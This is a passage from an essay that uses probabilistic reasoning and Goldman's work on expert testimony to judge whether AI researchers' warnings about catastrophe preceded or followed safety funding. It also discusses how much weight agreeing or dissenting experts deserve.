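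Early contact between funders and researchers comes to light through published notes, diaries and emails, and a lack of such records is only weak evidence that there was none. GiveWell, for example, published notes of its 2014 conversations, but its notes of talks with applicants and academics during the FLI competition are not available.

Finally, public dates lag behind private events on both timelines. For Russell, 30 months passed between the GiveWell conversation and the announcement of his centre. If lags that long are common, a warning published six months before a grant is very weak evidence that the concern came before the funding talks, but lags are unlikely to account for a lead of seven years. Lecture slides, referee reports and letters could date the concern, and the funder's internal memos could date the talks.

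### Four patterns and what each is worth

The possible combinations of concern and money support different conclusions.

| Pattern | Example | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Concern, then money | Russell | Good evidence for the origin claim if the lead is long and no donor was in sight |
| Money, then concern | Bengio | Evidence against the origin claim, which a long calm or a clear outside cause can offset |
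| Concern without money | Hinton before 2026 | Good evidence about that person, and proof that the concern doesn't require a grant |
| Money without concern | Dietterich | Proof that a grant doesn't always produce alarm |

When a researcher warns of catastrophe and never gets a grant, that is weaker evidence of the researcher's independence than people tend to assume. Someone who warned in the hope of money and failed to get it leaves the same public record. With the invented figures for later grants, 40 percent of independent researchers and 30 percent of money-driven ones never get one, so the absence of a grant would raise the odds of independence only from 3 to 1 to 4 to 1. Hinton's case is stronger than that because he had a job at Google and is not known to have applied for a grant. His case is more useful as evidence about other people. If the same technology could alarm Hinton without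 a grant, the starting odds that it also alarmed Bengio should go up.

Dietterich's 2015 grant may have paid for work he was already doing. In April 2014 he told GiveWell that he was researching how to give machines models of their own competence, so that they could avoid situations too complex for them, and the grant was for closely related work. Such a grant gives a researcher little reason to change his opinions.

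Measuring the effect of money requires counts of all four patterns, not just examples of each. Imagine 200 senior researchers, 40 of whom receive safety grants. Of those 40, 24 (60 percent) end up worried about catastrophe, compared with 40 (25 percent) of the other 160. That difference looks like strong evidence that the money influenced their views.

Suppose that 20 of 40 funded researchers were worried before they had any prospect of money, and 4 of the 20 calm ones became worried later. Of 160 unfunded researchers, 10 were worried at the start, and 30 of the 150 calm ones became worried later. In both groups, 20 percent of the calm researchers became worried, so the whole gap in worry between the groups comes from donors' choice of whom to fund. If 12 of the 20 calm recipients had become worried instead, the critics could point to a real effect. Nobody has collected these counts for AI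 researchers.

### Why agreeing witnesses can't simply be multiplied

The origin claims about Russell, Bengio and Hinton are separate, so showing that one is true doesn't establish the others. Their warnings, however, are all testimony about one hypothesis, that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. If each warning had a likelihood ratio of 3 and the men had reached their views independently, two warnings would turn even odds into 9 to 1, and all three would turn them into 27 to 1. Ten such warnings would give 59,049 to 1. The 2023 extinction statement has hundreds of signatories, but hardly anyone thinks it makes the hypothesis that certain, so multiplying the ratios this way must be a mistake.

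Goldman's point about followers explains the problem, and it can be written as a correction to the multiplication:

combined ratio = X's ratio × P(Y agrees | X agrees, risk is real) / P(Y agrees | X agrees, risk is not real)

Suppose X persuaded Y, and Y would have agreed 80 percent of the time if X was right and 70 percent if X was wrong. Y's ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.7, or about 1.14, and their combined ratio is about 3.4 to 1, not 9 to 1. If Y is a tougher critic who would have accepted a false argument only 40 percent of the time, Y's ratio is 2 and the combined ratio is 6 to 1. Bengio falls somewhere in this range relative to Russell on how hard AI is to control.

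Two people's opinions can also be dependent even if they have never spoken. Goldman argues that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third expert or group, and that novices have good reason to know this. He therefore rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that a novice may treat experts as independent until there is evidence otherwise. Bengio and Hinton apparently reached their conclusions separately, but both were reacting to large language models. If progress in those models is a sign of danger, they are like separate eyewitnesses to one event, but if fluent language makes people overrate a machine, both could have made the same mistake. LeCun was not alarmed, so the reaction wasn't automatic, and this makes Bengio and Hinton's agreement somewhat more informative.

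LeCun's own dissent is also evidence. If his dissent and Sutton's each have a likelihood ratio of one third, together they exactly cancel two independent warnings with ratios of 3 to 1 each. Weighing only the warnings would miss this. On Goldman's analysis, a small group of reliable and independent experts can also outweigh a large group that is neither.

Adelstein relied on numbers in his reply to Sacks, telling Roytburg that "even AI developers" think there is a few-percent chance of extinction. Many of those developers work for the same few companies and read the same arguments, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. Critics should likewise discount agreement among skeptical researchers who all rely on one argument, such as the claim that today's methods can't produce real reasoning.

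### Mistakes on both sides

Critics of the funding tend to make these mistakes:

- They treat any grant as disproof of independence, whatever its date, although a later grant is nearly as likely if the concern was independent.
- They apply facts about a whole network to one person. Weiss-Blatt's map of donors may affect the starting odds, but it can't replace a researcher's own timeline.
- They count one grant several times, as a payment, as a "link to effective altruism" and as a "conflict of interest". These are three descriptions of one fact, and it should change the odds once.

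Defenders have their own:

- They treat an early date as proof of the idea claim. Russell's concern was early, but in February 2014 he was already applying Bostrom's "paperclip argument", about a machine that pursues a trivial goal to disastrous lengths, both to programmed goals and to goals learned from rewards.
- They pile up early statements as if each were new evidence. Once the 2009 passage has shown that Russell took extinction seriously, a talk in 2013 and an article in 2014 do little more to show that his concern came before the money.
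- They treat an empty search as proof that no money or contact existed.

Both sides also choose the threshold for "concern" after seeing the dates, and in Bengio's case that choice can decide the answer.
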